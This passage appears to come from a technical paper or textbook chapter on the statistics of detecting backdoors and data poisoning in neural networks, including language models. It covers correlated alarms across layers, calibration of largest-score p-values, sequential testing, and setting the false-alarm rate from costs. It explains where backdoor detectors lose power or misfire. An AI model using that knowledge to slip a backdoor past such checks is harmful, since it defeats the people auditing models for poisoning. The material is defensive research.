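Two alarms on the same data are weaker evidence of poisoning than two independent alarms. If two tests each had a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% power, and their errors were independent, the share of alarms that are real would rise from 2% after one alarm to 27% after both. But the layers of one network process the same examples, so a natural subgroup that causes an outlier in one layer will probably cause one in the next, and the second alarm adds little evidence.

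Successive checkpoints, the copies of a network saved during training, have the same weakness. A defender who tests 20 late checkpoints might see no false alarms or nearly 20, and could mistake one natural subgroup for 20 confirmations of an attack.

The Bonferroni correction is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it is too strict when they mostly agree. In the running example with ten layers, it would raise the required spike strength only from 0.45 to 0.47 even if all ten tests always agreed. A defender with clean data sets for comparison can avoid this loss by recording each data set's highest score over all layers and ranking the suspect data set's highest score among the clean ones. The clean scores then reflect the same dependence between layers as the suspect's.

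### The largest score over several classes

A detector that examines every class and reports the most suspicious one also performs many tests. If K independent scores each have distribution function G, the probability that all of them lie below x is G(x)^K, so a largest score of x has p-value 1 − G(x)^K. For ten classes of white noise, G is given by the Tracy–Widom law, and a 5% test over all ten has a threshold of 1.749.

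Many backdoor detectors have no theoretical G and estimate it from the classes themselves. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, do this for language models that choose among K fixed answers. For each answer, their detector searches for a phrase that pushes the model towards it, while penalising phrases that resemble normal content for that answer. The score is the margin by which the model then prefers the answer. If μ* is the largest score, the p-value is

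1 − G(μ*)^(K−1),

with G fitted to the other K − 1 scores. The detector reports a backdoor when this is below 0.05.

The formula comes from *MM-BD* (2022), a detector for image classifiers. The paper states that the p-value is uniformly distributed when there is no attack. This would be nearly true if G were known (the exponent should be K, but that makes little difference). But G is fitted without the largest score even when the model is clean, so the fitted distribution is too narrow. Suppose a clean model's scores are exponentially distributed with mean 1, and the defender estimates only the mean. With seven classes, the six remaining scores average 0.73, and the nominal 5% test has a false-alarm rate of 21%. The rate is 17% with ten classes and 7% with 100.

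Li and colleagues tested ten clean models on a task with seven classes. One version of their detector flagged one model and the other flagged two, but ten models are too few to distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 21%. For tasks with fewer than five classes, they use a fixed threshold instead of the p-value.

More scores per class make the fit more reliable. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019) uses a score for every ordered pair of classes, 90 in all for ten classes, because an attacker may want images of one class misclassified as another. For each possible target class, a version described in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) fits G to the scores of the 81 pairs with other targets, then computes a p-value that accounts for taking the largest of the nine remaining scores. It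 also corrects for taking the smallest of the ten resulting p-values. If the p-values were independent, the smallest would have to be below 0.5% for an overall false-alarm rate of 5%.

These corrections cover only the classes within one model. A hub that scans 1,000 clean models and flags any with a correctly calibrated p-value below 5% should still expect 50 false alarms.

### Testing as data arrive

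A defender may also retest a data set as it grows. Testing after every new example while a class grows from 5,000 to 10,000 examples means 5,000 tests, but most of them almost repeat the one before.

The largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, which is n times that of the covariance matrix, fluctuates by order n^(1/3). Adding M examples changes the sum of squares along the old leading direction by a random amount of order √M, so it takes about n^(2/3) new examples to replace the old fluctuation with a new one. As the data set grows from N to 2N examples, there are roughly N^(1/3) effectively independent tests, as Bao and Xu (2026) explain for a related model in *Secular Dynamics and the LFL for β Corner Process*. For N = 5,000 this is about 17, though the argument gives only the order of magnitude.

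*A Law of Fractional Logarithm for Nested Complex Sample Covariance Matrices* (Yang, 2026) proved that the score of complex-valued noise keeps returning to values near (¼ ln N)^(2/3) as examples and features grow in proportion. *Law of fractional logarithm for random matrices* (Bao, Cipolloni and colleagues, 2025) had already proved the corresponding result for symmetric noise matrices. For real entries the level is (½ ln N)^(2/3), the score at which the exponential part of the Tracy–Widom tail equals N^(−1/3). If the same holds for real covariance matrices, a defender who keeps testing clean data with a fixed threshold is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however slowly the number of effective tests grows.

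A simple remedy is to give the kth test a false-alarm rate of α/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than α, so the chance of any false alarm is at most α, however long testing continues and however the tests depend on each other. With α = 5%, the 1,000th test has a false-alarm rate of about one in 20 million. For a class the size of the running example, its threshold is 1.785, the same as for a million simultaneous tests. Testing less often uses less of α on tests that nearly repeat earlier ones.

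### Choosing α from costs

A stricter test is not necessarily justified just because only a small share of alarms are real. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which concerns defences against AI-assisted fraud, illustrates this with telephone calls. More false alarms may be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call, because a callback is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent.

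Let π be the share of data sets that contain poison, M the cost of missing a backdoor and F the cost of investigating a clean data set. The expected cost per data set is

π(1 − power)M + (1 − π)αF.

Raising α increases both the power and the number of false alarms. It is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of α adds more than (1 − π)F/(πM) percentage points of power.

Suppose one data set in 1,000 contains the poison of the running example, with a spike strength of 0.43, and a missed backdoor costs $1 million. The next table gives the expected cost of scanning 1,000 data sets with either a quick inspection for $1,000 or a full investigation for $50,000. It excludes the cost of investigating the poisoned data set.

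| False-alarm rate α | Power | False alarms | Cost with $1,000 inspections | Cost with $50,000 investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 100 | $170,000 | $5.1 million |
| 5% | 90% | 50 | $150,000 | $2.6 million |
| 1% | 80% | 10 | $210,000 | $700,000 |
| 0.1% | 64% | 1 | $360,000 | $410,000 |
| One in a million | 22% | 0.001 | $780,000 | $780,000 |

With quick inspections, the 5% test is the best in the table, although only about 2% of its alarms are real. With full investigations, the best choice is a test at about 0.1%, and the 5% test costs more than never testing, which costs $1 million.

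When the clean and poisoned scores overlap, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues ignore these costs and choose the threshold that maximises the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. That threshold minimises the expected cost only if πM equals (1 − π)F. With one poisoned adapter in 1,000, a miss would have to cost 999 times as much as a false alarm, which is almost exactly the ratio for the quick inspections in the table.

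The best α also depends on the spike's strength. At a strength of 0.6, the one-in-a-million test has power above 99.9%, and its expected cost is below $1,000 for either kind of investigation. The share of data sets that are poisoned is usually uncertain too, and *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* recommends reporting results for a range of plausible values. If only one data set in 10,000 were poisoned, the best α for a $1,000 inspection would fall to about 1%.

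All these costs assume white noise. With feature variances of 0.9 and 1.1, the one-in-a-million test would flag about 250 of the 1,000 data sets. Fully investigating them would cost about $12.5 million, more than twelve times the expected loss from never testing.
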